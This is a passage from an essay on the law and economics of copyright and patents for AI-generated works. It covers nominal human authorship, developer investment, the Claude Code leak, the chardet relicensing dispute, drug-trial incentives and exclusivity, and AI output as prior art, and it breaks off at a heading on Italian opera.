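Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when something goes wrong with an automated system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

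A nominal author could end up in the same position. Suppose a studio pays a freelancer to retouch 200 generated pictures a day and credits the freelancer as the artist. If one picture turns out to copy a living illustrator's work, the illustrator's complaint and the public's anger will go to the freelancer first. Yet if the contract transfers the copyright, the studio keeps the $210 that the retouching secured on a picture, and the freelancer gets only a few minutes' pay. Many people can do this work, so competition keeps the fee close to an ordinary wage.

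The legal scholar Matt Blaszczyk argues that the human authorship threshold is mostly rhetoric. Several features of American law support this criticism. The person's contribution needs only minimal creativity, a company can be the legal author of its employees' work, and the Copyright Office accepts most statements about how a work was made without checking them. An industry could keep producing nearly everything by machine while officials continued to say that copyright belongs to human creators.

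The refusals are harder to reconcile with this view. Sahni started with his own photograph and Allen used hundreds of prompts to make his picture, yet neither has the copyright he wanted. The threshold does exclude some people, including artists who did a lot of work through AI, while someone who adds a caption at the end can own at least the caption.

### What the requirement may draw out

The requirement can also lead to better work. A studio that has to pay an editor to secure ownership may as well have the editor improve the work, for example by pointing out that a story makes no sense or cutting the weak half of a song. In the earlier example, editing that did not improve the picture was worth buying only if it cost less than $210. If five hours of editing also made the picture worth $100 more to buyers, the studio would buy them even at a cost of $300, which neither ownership nor the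 improvement would justify alone.

Records strengthen this effect when doing real work is the easiest way to produce a convincing record. A plaintiff who changed the light in the seventh version himself can easily tell a court why. One who let an agent run overnight would have to invent reasons and defend them under questioning. Software that saves each version automatically makes honest proof almost effortless, but it makes a log with no real work behind it just as easy to produce, so the explanation matters more than the number of entries.

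The American approach adds a different incentive, because protection grows with the human contribution. A producer who wants more than thin protection has to put more human expression into the work. A novelist who rewrites half of a generated draft owns much more of the book than one who rewrites a page. This incentive works best for text and music, where a person's share can be large and recognisable, and less well for a single image with a few retouched corners.

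Ladhani warns that the uncertainty of the case-by-case approach may lead some creators to hide their use of AI and others to avoid it. She proposes that the Copyright Office examine the nature, extent and perceptibility of the human contribution, in that order. A clearer test would help people who do real creative work with AI, but it would also let everyone else work out the minimum they must contribute to own the result.

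### Evidence of bunching

No published study appears to have measured whether people tend to add just enough human work to qualify for ownership. The closest figures are counts of copyright registrations for works with AI-generated material. The Copyright Office had registered hundreds of these works by January 2025. Schliep's *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (2026) reports that the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, put the total at more than 6,000 in April 2026. On 12 May, she told senators that it was more than 7,000 (*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, 2026).

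At least 6,000 registrations of works with disclosed AI material were therefore made in about 16 months. The Office issued 415,780 registrations in fiscal year 2025 (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025). At that rate, works with disclosed AI material made up slightly more than 1 per cent of all registrations over the same 16 months.

The increase began around the time of the Office's report on AI and the registration of Keirsey's picture, as one would expect if producers had learned how to qualify. But AI use was also growing quickly, and applicants may have become more honest about it. The count includes both a novel with one generated illustration and a generated picture with one human brushstroke, and it omits anyone who added a human but never registered.

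People also have to know where a legal threshold is before they can adjust their work to meet it. In its March 2023 guidance, the U.S. Copyright Office noted that some applicants had named an AI system as author or co-author. Those applicants were evidently not arranging their work to fit the human authorship requirement.

Software companies seem more attentive to ownership. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses using AI to write programs from plain-language instructions are documenting their engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets. This fits the prediction that producers add a human where ownership is worth most, but it doesn't prove that the involvement is nominal. A company would want experienced engineers on its most valuable projects regardless of the law, and good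 records are useful for other reasons.

Registration records could provide a better test. Applicants briefly describe what the human author contributed, and the records are public. Researchers could check whether claims to the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of AI material in single images became more common after January 2025, and whether the images themselves changed. If only the wording changed, applicants were probably adapting their descriptions to the rule. Perlmutter told the senators that the Office planned further guidance on disclaimers later in 2026. If the guidance requires applicants to describe the AI's part more precisely, researchers will have better data, and producers will find it harder to make a token contribution look like a claim to the whole work.

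## Investment in autonomous systems for text, images, music and software

Building an AI system costs its developer, the company that builds and runs it, far more than making any one picture. The developer earns most of its money by charging people to use the system. The human authorship requirement directly reduces the income of users, who make things with the system and sell them, but it reduces the developer's income only if users respond by paying less for the system.

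### How the missing copyright reaches a developer

Thaler told the Supreme Court that refusing copyright to machine-made work would discourage investment in creative AI. That effect depends on three steps and can shrink at each one. Users must lose income because others can copy their output, some users must then give up the system or pay less for it, and the developer must then spend less on the next one.

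Suppose a million people could sell AI-generated pictures at a profit of $1 each, and their potential yearly sales are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 pictures. A subscription to the image generator costs $240 a year, so the 760,000 people who can sell more than 240 pictures buy one. If losing copyright cuts their profit by 32 per cent, about as much as prices fell on freelance platforms, a user has to sell 353 pictures to cover the subscription, and 647,000 people still buy it. The developer's income falls by 15 per cent, from $182 million to $155 million. If the developer also earns $182 million from people who never sell their pictures, such as teachers making slides, its total income falls by about 7 per cent.

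Thaler is therefore right that copyright in AI outputs can encourage investment. A system that cost $160 million a year to build and run, and had only picture sellers as customers, would cover its costs only if its outputs were protected by copyright. The size of the overall effect depends on how many real systems are that close to breaking even.

When the appeals court ruled against Thaler, Judge Millett did not try to estimate how requiring a human author affects investment in autonomous systems. Her strongest answer to him was that people who create with AI can still obtain copyright, so the rule does not harm a user who contributes enough of the work. She added that if the rule ever did hold back new works, Congress would have to decide whether to change it.

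The U.S. Copyright Office considered the same argument in January 2025 and concluded that existing incentives are enough. About half of the public comments it had received discussed what should be copyrightable, and the vast majority of commenters agreed that existing law was adequate. They were not a random sample, and many of the artists among them had reason to oppose rights for their new competitors. Some of them feared instead that a flood of AI material would leave people with less reason to create.

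The official view is persuasive for developers, who have other ways to protect what they build. A developer can own the copyright in code its engineers write, patent a new technique, and keep its trained model secret on its own servers. Secrecy probably matters most, because training sets a model's billions of parameters automatically, and it is unclear whether anyone is their author. Developers also have little use for rights in the output. For example, Anthropic, which makes Claude, assigns its customers whatever rights it has in their outputs, "if any".

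Developers have invested heavily under the present rule. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion on a broader count, and says that it had raised $141 billion and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

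These figures show that a developer may invest even when no one can own the output, but not how much more developers would have invested if someone could. They also come from a company whose customers use its systems for many purposes besides selling copies. A small company that makes only a music generator, and whose customers all hope to license their songs, is much more exposed to the lack of ownership.

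### The fall in prices for AI art

The best evidence that users lose money is that the price of AI art projects fell 32 per cent after a federal district court's ruling. Yang and Zhang take the figure from Li, Cheah and Kim's (2025) article in *Decision Support Systems* on online labour markets, where clients hire freelancers by the project.

Freelancers who received 32 per cent less for each project would need 47 per cent more projects to earn as much as before. Lower prices normally attract some extra customers, so their total income probably fell by less than a third. Clients who did not need to own the picture benefited from the lower price.

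Image generators were also improving during this period, and more people were learning to use them, which would have pushed prices down even without the ruling. A comparison with handmade art on the same platforms can control for changes that affect both kinds of work, such as a slump in advertising, but not for changes that affect only AI art. It can also exaggerate the ruling's effect if clients who wanted to own their pictures switched to human artists, raising the price of handmade art and widening the gap.

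A 32 per cent fall in earnings from AI work may not stop freelancers from using AI. Suppose a freelancer charges $100 for an AI project that takes two hours and $300 for a handmade picture that takes ten. The AI project pays $50 an hour before the ruling and $34 after it, which is still more than the $30 an hour from the handmade picture. The freelancer earns less but keeps using the system, so the developer loses nothing.

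Losses may be larger elsewhere than in freelance projects, because prices could fall much further for sellers who depend on licences, such as stock photo libraries.

### Earning money without owning the output

Someone who sells an unowned work has the market to themselves until the first copy appears. If the work costs *F* to make and earns *m* a day before then, the seller needs a head start of *F*/*m* days to break even.

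| Work | Cost to make | Income per day | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | $0.05 | $1 | about an hour |
| Generated song, chosen and edited | $200 | $10 | 20 days |
| Generated feature film | $2 million | $20,000 | 100 days |

These figures are hypothetical. The picture, like the $50 repair manual, recovers its cost before most imitators would notice it. The film needs more than three months to recover its cost, and somebody could post a copy within hours of its release. Falling production costs shorten the head start every kind of work needs, but they also make it easier for rivals to produce something similar without copying.

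Some creators do not sell copies. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, describes a viral AI video in which a character solves a series of problems with an umbrella. A few angry viewers said they would take the character because it had no copyright. Guadamuz thinks many such characters would qualify for copyright, since artists often design them by traditional methods before animating them with AI. But he adds that many of these creators don't care about copyright because they want attention, and some invite others to reuse their characters. Being copied can bring a creator more viewers, but it takes viewers away when the copy doesn't credit the creator.

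Subscriptions work when customers want new items more than old ones. A service that composes background music for a shop all day would lose little if someone recorded its output, because the shop would soon tire of the recording. A seller can also rely on its name, since trademark law protects names and logos regardless of who or what made the product. Anyone could reprint a publisher's AI-generated crosswords, but only the publisher could sell them under its own title.

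Secrecy is less useful for pictures and songs, because customers have to see or hear them. It works better for things that customers use without seeing, such as a program on a company's server or the prompts behind a popular image style. A music service can stream its songs only to people who accept its terms, but those terms would not bind anyone else who obtained a leaked recording.

These methods favour a company that already has servers, regular customers and a known name over an individual who has only one excellent generated film. Leaving output unowned may therefore reduce total investment only slightly but shift it from single expensive works to services that steadily produce cheap ones.

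### Copyright in outputs and the quality of later systems

Yang and Zhang use the second half of their model to study how protection for AI work affects the next generation of systems. Creators first choose whether to work by hand or use AI. The AI company then obtains training material, improves its system and sets a price, and creators choose again. Yang and Zhang assume that competition forces the company to offer creators the best deal it can without losing money.

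Each further gain in a system's quality takes more training material. Under the formula used for the paper's charts, raising quality from 0.8 to 0.9 takes about 1.7 times as much material as raising it from 0.7 to 0.8. The paper also assumes that only good human work can improve a system, because training on AI output has been found to make systems worse.

If plenty of old human work is still available for training and an AI company has to pay for it, stronger protection for AI output leads to better systems. Creators who can earn more from AI output will pay more for a better tool, and the company spends that money on training material. If the work is just as plentiful but free to train on, protection doesn't affect quality, because the company uses all of it anyway.

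Once an AI company has used up the existing training material, it depends on new work that people make by hand. Stronger protection for AI output lets creators earn more from it, so fewer of them work by hand and there is less new material for training. If the company can train on people's work for free, stronger protection leads to a worse system later on.

The table applies these formulas to the earlier example, which starts with a system of quality 0.7. The market doubles between the two periods, as in Yang and Zhang's charts. As before, φ is the protection ratio.

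| φ | Later quality, with plenty of old material at $200 a work | Later quality, with only new handmade work, free to use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

In the middle column, weak protection leaves the company with too little income to buy anything, so the system does not improve. In the last column, 37 of every 100 creators produce a good handmade work when φ is 0.15, but only 19 do when it is 0.50. At 0.75 nobody works by hand, so the system has nothing new to learn from.

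Real conditions may lie between the two columns. Yang and Zhang find that when new handmade work is the only training material and the company has to pay for it, the AI's later quality first rises and then falls as protection for AI output gets stronger. The fees keep some creators working by hand, which delays the shortage of training material. But if American courts let companies train for free, a government that cares mainly about AI progress would do best with very weak protection for AI output once the old material runs out.

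Two studies of image platforms suggest that AI can reduce the supply of human work. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, examined Pixiv, an anime- and manga-style art site, after the launch of a prominent image generator. Established illustrators who did not adopt AI as their main tool posted significantly less. Comic artists' posting changed less, because comics need a consistent style across images. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, describes a similar result on an image marketplace, where AI increased sales but displaced human creators.

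Neither result came from a change in copyright. The Pixiv result came partly from illustrations losing viewers' attention, and weaker protection for AI work would not necessarily restore it. Such protection may therefore affect the supply of human work less than the example suggests.

Yang and Zhang assume that AI output is useless for training, though they say their conclusions would still hold if it were merely less useful than human work. They leave out what developers learn from users' reactions. Systems that write code can also practise on problems that a computer checks automatically, so a shortage of human work should hold back systems for fiction and painting more than systems for programming.

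### Who owns code that an AI system wrote

Software is a harder case for the official view because so much commercial code may now be unowned. Guadamuz collects public figures on how much code AI generates. Microsoft's chief executive said in early 2025 that AI was generating 20 to 30 per cent of the code in the company's repositories. Google reported in 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 25 per cent in 2024, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman put his company's share at about 80 per cent. The companies count in different ways, and some sell AI coding tools, which gives them a reason to choose a flattering measure.

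Guadamuz points out that if nobody owned any of that code, one of the world's most profitable industries would be largely in the public domain, even though licences, company valuations, mergers and funding rounds all rely on software copyright. He doubts that the law is so simple. An engineer who designs a program's structure, writes some parts and rewrites others has a reasonable claim to be an author, but one who only describes the desired program has a weak claim under the Copyright Office's rule on prompts. In an article published by the law firm McKool Smith, the lawyer Susan Goldsmith says the "jury is out" on whether directing an AI system to write code can amount to authorship.

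An employment contract does not solve this problem because, as Thaler's case showed, employment cannot create a copyright in code that no person wrote. O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote?* tells programmers that their employer owns the code they produce at work, whether they or Claude wrote it. This is sound advice about a dispute between programmer and employer, but a stranger who obtained a copy of code that no person wrote could use it.

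Companies seem to accept the risk of copying because AI saves so much money. If a program costs $10 million to write by hand and $4 million with AI, AI is the better choice as long as the company expects to lose less than $6 million from copying. For a program that stays on the company's servers, that loss may be close to zero, because a rival would have to obtain the code before copying it. A game that runs on the customer's computer is easier to copy. Businesses that document their engineers' work and keep people on valuable projects, as Law360 reports, can reduce the risk further and still keep most of the savings.

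Even a secure copyright protects software less than a novel, because a competitor may generally study how a program works and write a similar one. *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, published by Tech Policy Press, notes that protecting what the code does requires a patent, which is slower and harder to get.

### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is a program that lets Claude write and edit software on a programmer's computer. According to Freire's *AI Code Leak Exposes the Fault Lines of Copyright* (2026), Anthropic accidentally exposed the program's source code on 31 March 2026 and immediately turned to copyright law to limit the damage. It sent notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which copyright owners use to have copies taken off websites.

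Those notices depend on somebody owning the code. *Will Anthropic stop boasting its 100% vibe coded computer programs* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) notes that Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, had said that Claude was writing all of Claude Code. If Claude wrote all 512,000 leaked lines and the engineers contributed only prompts, the program might have no copyright. The public statements do not establish how much of the code the engineers wrote or rearranged.

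An illustrator who uses AI may want to hide it, but a company that sells AI has a reason to exaggerate how much the AI did. Krieger's statement helps to sell a coding tool but would hurt the company in a copyright lawsuit. Investors should therefore be cautious when a company claims that AI did most of the work, since that claim attracts customers, and courts should be cautious when it claims that AI did little, since that claim helps it sue copyists.

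The company could not easily rely on trade secrecy instead. The Innovation Attorney's *The Claude Source Code Leak* explains that accidentally publishing the code severely weakens any claim to have taken reasonable care to keep it secret. Trade secret law also works best against a single thief and is poorly suited to a file that people around the world copied within hours.

The leak therefore damaged two forms of protection, but the business seems to have survived. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note from the second quarter, estimated Claude Code's recurring revenue at $2.5 billion a year and growing, and called the product the company's main advantage over its competitors. The leaked files did not include the Claude model, which provides most of the product's capability and runs on Anthropic's servers. A copy of the program would also have gone out of date as the company released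 new versions. A company that sold the same 512,000 lines as a finished product, without a paid service, would have been in a much worse position.

### A program rewritten to change its licence

A dispute over chardet, a small free program that detects which character set a text uses, shows AI weakening copyright in code that people wrote. According to Corbet (2026) in *The relicensing of chardet*, Mark Pilgrim wrote the program and released version 1.0 in 2006 under the LGPL. This copyleft licence lets anyone use and change the code, but people who distribute a changed version must offer it on the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for years, released version 7.0.0 in March 2026 under the much looser MIT licence.

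Blanchard made the new version partly to improve the program's performance and partly because of its license. According to Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy*, an attempt in 2015 to include chardet in Python's standard library had failed because of the LGPL. The new version kept the old name and the same commands, so other programs could use it without changes.

Blanchard says, in an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that he began in an empty folder without access to the old code and told Claude not to base anything on code under the LGPL or a related licence. He then reviewed, tested and revised every part of the result with Claude's help. He concludes that version 7.0.0 is an independent work and that the old licence therefore does not apply.

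The traditional way to copy a program's function legally is for one team to study the original and a separate team, which has never seen it, to write the replacement from a description. Blanchard did not use this method. He knew the old code well, and Claude had probably been trained on it, since it had been public for twenty years, but neither fact proves copying. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the latest version of the LGPL, said in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected material from the old version in the new one, and that he saw no basis at that time for requiring the LGPL.

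Armin Ronacher, a programmer who had also wanted a version outside the LGPL family, argues in *AI And The Ship of Theseus* (2026) that if code becomes easy to write, it also becomes easy to rewrite. When a rewrite takes a team a year, copyright in the original gives its owner a long lead. When one maintainer and an AI system can do it, that lead almost disappears, even though the original has a human author and a valid copyright. Granting copyright to AI-written code would not restore the lead, because the new code does not copy the old.

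If Claude determined nearly all of the new code in the rewrite, there may be little copyright for the MIT licence to cover, and users could ignore its terms. Blanchard would not lose much, because the MIT licence requires hardly anything beyond keeping the notice. But a copyleft project would lose the threat of a copyright lawsuit, its only way to stop companies from taking the code and keeping their improvements private. As AI writes more of the code, volunteers who contribute in return for other people's improvements may have less reason to do so.

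### Theorems

AI laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI invest in proving theorems even though nobody can own a theorem. Copyright can protect the wording of a proof but not the theorem or the reasoning, and patent law does not cover mathematical truths.

AI laboratories have several reasons to produce and publish mathematical proofs even if no one can own them. A proof of a famous conjecture is an unusually convincing advertisement because outsiders can check it step by step. Proofs are also good training material, since a computer can check whether the system has succeeded. Credit goes to whoever publishes first, so a laboratory that kept a proof secret would risk losing it. Human mathematicians have long worked on similar terms, with universities paying their salaries and prizes and reputation rewarding their discoveries.

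Copying helps the prover of a theorem, because every paper that uses the result adds to the credit, but it would ruin a film studio whose only income came from tickets. The laboratories can also afford to give theorems away, like free samples, because they charge for the systems that find them. The comparison with theorems fits a software company that publishes its code and sells hosting, or a musician who gives away generated songs to fill concerts, much better than it fits a publisher that sells only books.

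## Inventions that are expensive to bring to market

Unlike a theorem, which anyone can use once it is proved, a new drug molecule is worth very little until clinical trials show that it is safe and effective. An AI system may suggest a molecule cheaply, but the trials cost as much as they would for one found by a chemist. The argument that AI output needs no owner because it costs little to make therefore applies only to finding the molecule.

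The high cost of bringing an invention to market makes ownership important only if rivals can avoid that cost. Even if Boeing had no patents, a company imitating its 787 airliner would have to spend nearly as much as Boeing did. Drugs are much cheaper to copy than to develop. Roin (2009), in *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability*, put the average cost of bringing a new drug to market at more than $800 million, about half of it for clinical trials. The maker of a generic copy could rely on those trials and spent only about $2 million on approval.

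### A molecule that nobody tests

Suppose an AI system designs a molecule at a cost of $1 million. The trials would cost $250 million and have a 20 per cent chance of success. A successful drug would sell for 20 years, earning $150 million a year while its maker is the only seller and $10 million a year once generic copies arrive.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, assume that a company runs the trials if its expected years of protection, multiplied by its yearly profit, cover the cost. Adding the small income after generics arrive, and ignoring the fact that later income is worth less than earlier income, the condition is

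*s* × [*T* × *M* + (*N* − *T*) × *G*] ≥ *C*.

Here *s* is the chance of success, *T* the years of exclusivity, *N* the years the drug sells, *M* and *G* the yearly profits before and after generics arrive, and *C* the cost of the trials.

| Years of exclusivity | Expected income | Gain or loss after trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 million | −$210 million |
| 5 | $180 million | −$70 million |
| 7 | $236 million | −$14 million |
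| 12 | $376 million | +$126 million |

The company runs the trials only if it expects at least seven and a half years of exclusivity. Without exclusivity, it would not run them even if the drug were certain to work, because sales of $10 million a year for 20 years would bring in only $200 million.

If patients would gain $400 million a year from the drug at generic prices, the trials would be worth $1.6 billion to society on average, more than six times their cost. Even if high prices cut that gain to $300 million a year during 12 years of exclusivity, the trials would still be worth $1.36 billion. Society would therefore lose much more if the drug went untested than if it were sold at high prices for those 12 years.

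Cheaper discovery does not change the decision whether to fund trials. An AI system could change it by choosing molecules well enough to raise the chance of success from 20 to 28 per cent, because five years of exclusivity would then just cover the cost of the trials.

### Drugs that companies leave undeveloped

A molecule cannot be patented if no person conceived it, as Stephen Thaler found when he sought patents on inventions he credited to his AI system, DABUS. Drug companies already face this problem with some molecules that people discovered, because a drug is unpatentable if an earlier publication disclosed it or made it obvious, even if nobody has tested the drug.

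Roin found that drug companies check whether a compound can be patented at least three times before clinical trials. Scientists cross unpatentable compounds off their first list, a patent attorney examines the few that remain, and lawyers review the patents again shortly before the trials. His evidence comes from medicinal chemistry textbooks, academic researchers and interviews with people in the industry.

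In 1962 a change in government policy made it hard for companies to patent compounds that chemists had first made with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency. Companies stopped testing those compounds for medical uses until the government changed the policy again. The compounds had not become less promising, so this is good evidence that ownership affected what companies tested.

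The patent office refused a patent on using finasteride, a drug for enlarged prostates, to prevent prostate cancer, because men already taking it would have received that benefit without knowing it. The National Cancer Institute paid for a trial, which found that the drug reduced the incidence of prostate cancer by almost 25 per cent. Some doctors worried that the drug might increase the risk of aggressive cancers, and no company had a reason to pay for more studies or promote the new use. Roin accepts, however, that companies might have avoided such long trials even with a patent.

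Companies rarely announce the drugs they drop, so nobody can count them. Roin argues that a patentable drug seldom replaces a dropped one, since good candidates are scarce and companies should already be pursuing every profitable drug. That argument is weaker when an early search produces several compounds that work about equally well. If an AI system suggested hundreds of good molecules, a company could more easily find one that a chemist had changed enough to patent.

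Some drugs would reach the market without patents. Roin cites a 1980s survey in which companies said that 65 per cent of new drugs would not have reached the market without patent protection. Companies had an interest in giving a high figure, but even that figure leaves about a third of new drugs that did not depend on patents.

### Cancer trials and effective patent life

Drug companies usually apply for a patent before clinical trials begin, so testing uses up part of the patent's 20-year term. The time left when the drug goes on sale is its effective patent life. In the example, eight years of testing leave 12 years of exclusivity, so the trials are worth running. If testing takes 14 years, six years of exclusivity remain and the expected income falls to $208 million, so the company does not run the trials even though it has a patent.

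Budish and colleagues tested whether companies avoid research that takes a long time. They studied cancer because trials usually have to show that patients live longer, which takes more time when patients already survive for years. They matched clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage.

Patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs had a five-year survival rate of about 10 per cent and were eligible for nearly 12,000 trials. Patients whose cancer had not spread had a survival rate of about 70 per cent and were eligible for just over 6,000. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 patient groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials.

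Early cancers might be harder to study, so the researchers compared blood cancers with other cancers. Regulators often accept blood cell counts as evidence that a leukaemia drug works, so companies need not wait to see how long patients live. Among blood cancers, those with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. This suggests that the length of trials, rather than a lack of promising treatments, explains much of the pattern in other cancers.

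Society also prefers quick results, so some decline in long-term research would be reasonable. But the decline was steeper for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones. All six drugs that US regulators had approved to prevent cancer either relied on a quicker measure than survival or depended on publicly funded trials.

Budish and colleagues estimated that American cancer patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of longer waits for trial results. They valued the loss at $89 billion, with a range of $7 billion to $172 billion. These are estimates of what faster trials might have saved, and longer patents alone would not have recovered the whole loss.

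The study cannot separate the effect of patents from companies' general impatience for profits. It also does not examine AI inventions, which would have no patent life. Its results support the prediction that companies avoid trials that would leave little patent time once they finish, but they do not show how many trials companies would forgo without any patents. Budish and colleagues write in a working paper that there is surprisingly little evidence on how patent length affects research.

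More protection is not always better. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs*, a study of cancer drugs, suggests that high returns may have drawn too much research into cancer at the expense of other diseases. It cites a count of 4,006 randomised cancer drug trials in 2017, about half of all drug trials.

### Protection that needs no inventor

Several American policies reward drug development regardless of who invented the drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, delays generic copies for a period after it approves the original drug. This is called data exclusivity because it prevents rivals from relying on the original company's trial data, though they can still run their own trials.

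| Support | What the developer gets | Does it need a human inventor? |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | 20 years from the application | Yes |
| Data exclusivity, new active ingredient | 5 years from approval | No |
| Data exclusivity, new use or form of an old ingredient | 3 years from approval | No |
| Orphan-drug exclusivity, for rare diseases | 7 years from approval | No |
| Exclusivity for biologic drugs | 12 years from approval | No |
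| Public funding | Some or all of the cost of trials | No |
| Prize | A payment for success | Only if its rules say so |

Biologic drugs, such as antibodies, are medicines made from living cells. They get 12 years of exclusivity even without a patent, so an AI-designed antibody with the costs and profits in the example would be worth testing. An ordinary pill gets five years, or a little over six in practice because the FDA takes time to approve a generic. With the same costs and profits and no patent, a company testing a pill would expect to lose about $33 million.

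Orphan-drug exclusivity covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, and some more common diseases whose treatments could not recover their costs. It is stronger than data exclusivity because the FDA will not approve another company's version of the same drug for that disease. Industry executives told Roin that its seven-year term is sometimes long enough, partly because these drugs need fewer trials and cost less to market.

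Public funding could let generic makers sell the drug as soon as it is approved. Roin doubts the government could do this reliably. Companies keep their discarded molecules secret, government laboratories lack the skills to turn a molecule into a drug ready for trials, and Congress tends to underfund clinical research. An AI system could help a public laboratory rediscover those molecules, but the laboratory would still need money for clinical research.

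A prize leaves the choice of molecules to companies. If the company in the example had five years of exclusivity, a $350 million prize for success would cover its expected loss. With no exclusivity, the prize would have to be $1.05 billion, but patients would pay generic prices from the start. Setting a payment that reflects how useful the drug is would be difficult.

Roin prefers to lengthen the FDA's delay to between 10 and 14 years. The reward would go to whoever completed the trials, which are the expensive part, so it would work equally well whether the molecule came from a chemist, an old journal or an AI system. Several companies might race to test the same molecule, but Roin suggests the FDA could avoid this by allowing only one to begin trials.

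These substitutes are much less useful outside medicine. A company might spend $250 million testing AI-designed materials for a longer-lasting battery, and a rival could then buy the battery and analyse it. No agency would delay the rival's copy. The company would have to rely on its head start, secrecy about how it makes the material, or a patent for something a person invented.

### Abbott's case for patents on AI inventions

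It is unclear whether any company has dropped a product because an AI system invented it. The closest reported case is Siemens. In a podcast from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the host describes a case study in which Siemens could not apply for patents on several AI-generated inventions because it could not identify a person as the inventor. Siemens could still have used the inventions or kept them secret, so the case doesn't show that it dropped a product. A company with a valuable molecule may also find a chemist to name as the inventor, so the requirement for a human inventor may affect patent applications more often than products.

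The legal scholar Ryan Abbott argues that the law should recognise AI inventors. He is also an advocate for this position, as one of the patent attorneys behind the DABUS applications. *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (Abbott, 2016) argues that recognising AI inventors would encourage people to develop creative computers. His submission to the USPTO, *Request for Comments on Patenting Artificial Intelligence Inventions* (Abbott, 2019), sets out the argument in more detail. He would list the AI system as the inventor and give the patent to the system's owner.

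Abbott expects that patents on AI-generated inventions would make inventive AI systems worth more, so companies would build more of them. Owners would publish inventions that they might otherwise keep secret, and they would have a reason to pay for development. Companies would also no longer have to use human researchers just to get a patent when AI could do the work more efficiently. In the drug example, a molecule that isn't worth testing without a patent has an expected profit of $126 million with 12 years of patent protection, and some of that profit could pay for the AI system.

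The main objection to patenting AI output is that the patents could block other people's work. Suppose one company owns a patent on a drug molecule, another owns a patent on a method of using it, and each wants $70 million before anyone starts a trial. If the $140 million total is more than the expected profit, nobody will run the trial. A company might collect such patents without ever intending to test a drug if AI makes patent claims cheap to produce. Patents would then discourage the development that is supposed to justify them.

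Abbott proposes making patents harder to get as AI improves. To be patented, an invention must not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. He argues that this person should be assumed to use AI once ordinary researchers do, and that an inventive AI system should eventually replace the person as the standard. Companies could then not patent what common AI systems would easily produce. Abbott accepts that every invention might one day be obvious under this test, which would end patents in their present form.

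That would reduce blocking, but it would also remove the reward for running trials. Roin had pointed out that the drugs most likely to work can be the hardest to patent, because earlier research makes them look obvious. Suppose a better AI system doubled the molecule's chance of success to 40 per cent and every competitor had the same system. The molecule would be a better investment for society but too obvious to patent. Without exclusivity, its expected income would be $80 million, far less than the cost of the trials. Recognising AI inventors would therefore help most while inventive systems are uncommon, whereas longer data exclusivity would keep working after such systems became common.

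### AI output as prior art

Unowned AI output can also prevent people from patenting their own inventions. An invention is not new if it was disclosed in prior art, the information that was already public when somebody applied for the patent. In an official notice in April 2024, the USPTO asked for public comments on how AI affects prior art, including whether the law requires a human to have written or published it.

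Suppose somebody uses AI to generate a list of ten million molecules, with instructions for making and using them, and posts it online. A chemist who has never seen the list later discovers one of those molecules. If the list counts as prior art, the chemist's company cannot patent the molecule itself. With only five years of data exclusivity, the company would not run the $250 million trials. A rival could publish such a list to stop others from getting patents, without testing any of the molecules.

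Examiners and courts presume that a publication tells readers enough to make and use what it describes. WilmerHale's *USPTO Requests Comments Regarding AI's Impact* (2024) notes that this presumption currently applies whether a person or a machine produced the publication. An applicant can challenge the presumption, but the patent scholar Dennis Crouch (2024) points out that proving a negative is difficult. He also wanted evidence of how serious the problem is. Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes Request for Comments* warns that a flood of AI publications could be expensive for examiners to search and for applicants to overcome.

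Posting a file online may not be enough to create prior art. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *IPO Comments on Impact of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024) treats public accessibility as the main test and recommends guidance to help examiners decide when a disclosure meets it. CIPA, the professional body for British patent attorneys, thinks the patent system is generally coping with AI but suggests that the presumption about AI documents might be worth reviewing. The company in the example might also be able to patent a new medical use that the list did not mention. Roin notes that such patents sometimes give a company enough protection to develop a drug.

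Roin proposed a narrower rule before generative AI existed. A publication would prevent a later drug patent only if it contained enough information to have supported a patent itself. A bare list of chemical structures would usually fail that test, so a company could still patent a molecule on the list and pay for its trials. The rule would help less if AI systems could also give reliable instructions for making each molecule and a credible medical use for it.

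## What earlier unowned works show about creation and reuse

AI output is too new for anyone to have observed the long-term effects of leaving it unowned, but other unowned works have existed for centuries. Some lost their copyright because a publisher forgot to renew it, and others appeared in places without copyright law. Economists can therefore compare similar works under different rules. Some comparisons test whether protection leads people to create more, and others measure how much harder it makes it for people to read or reuse a work later.

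### Italian opera

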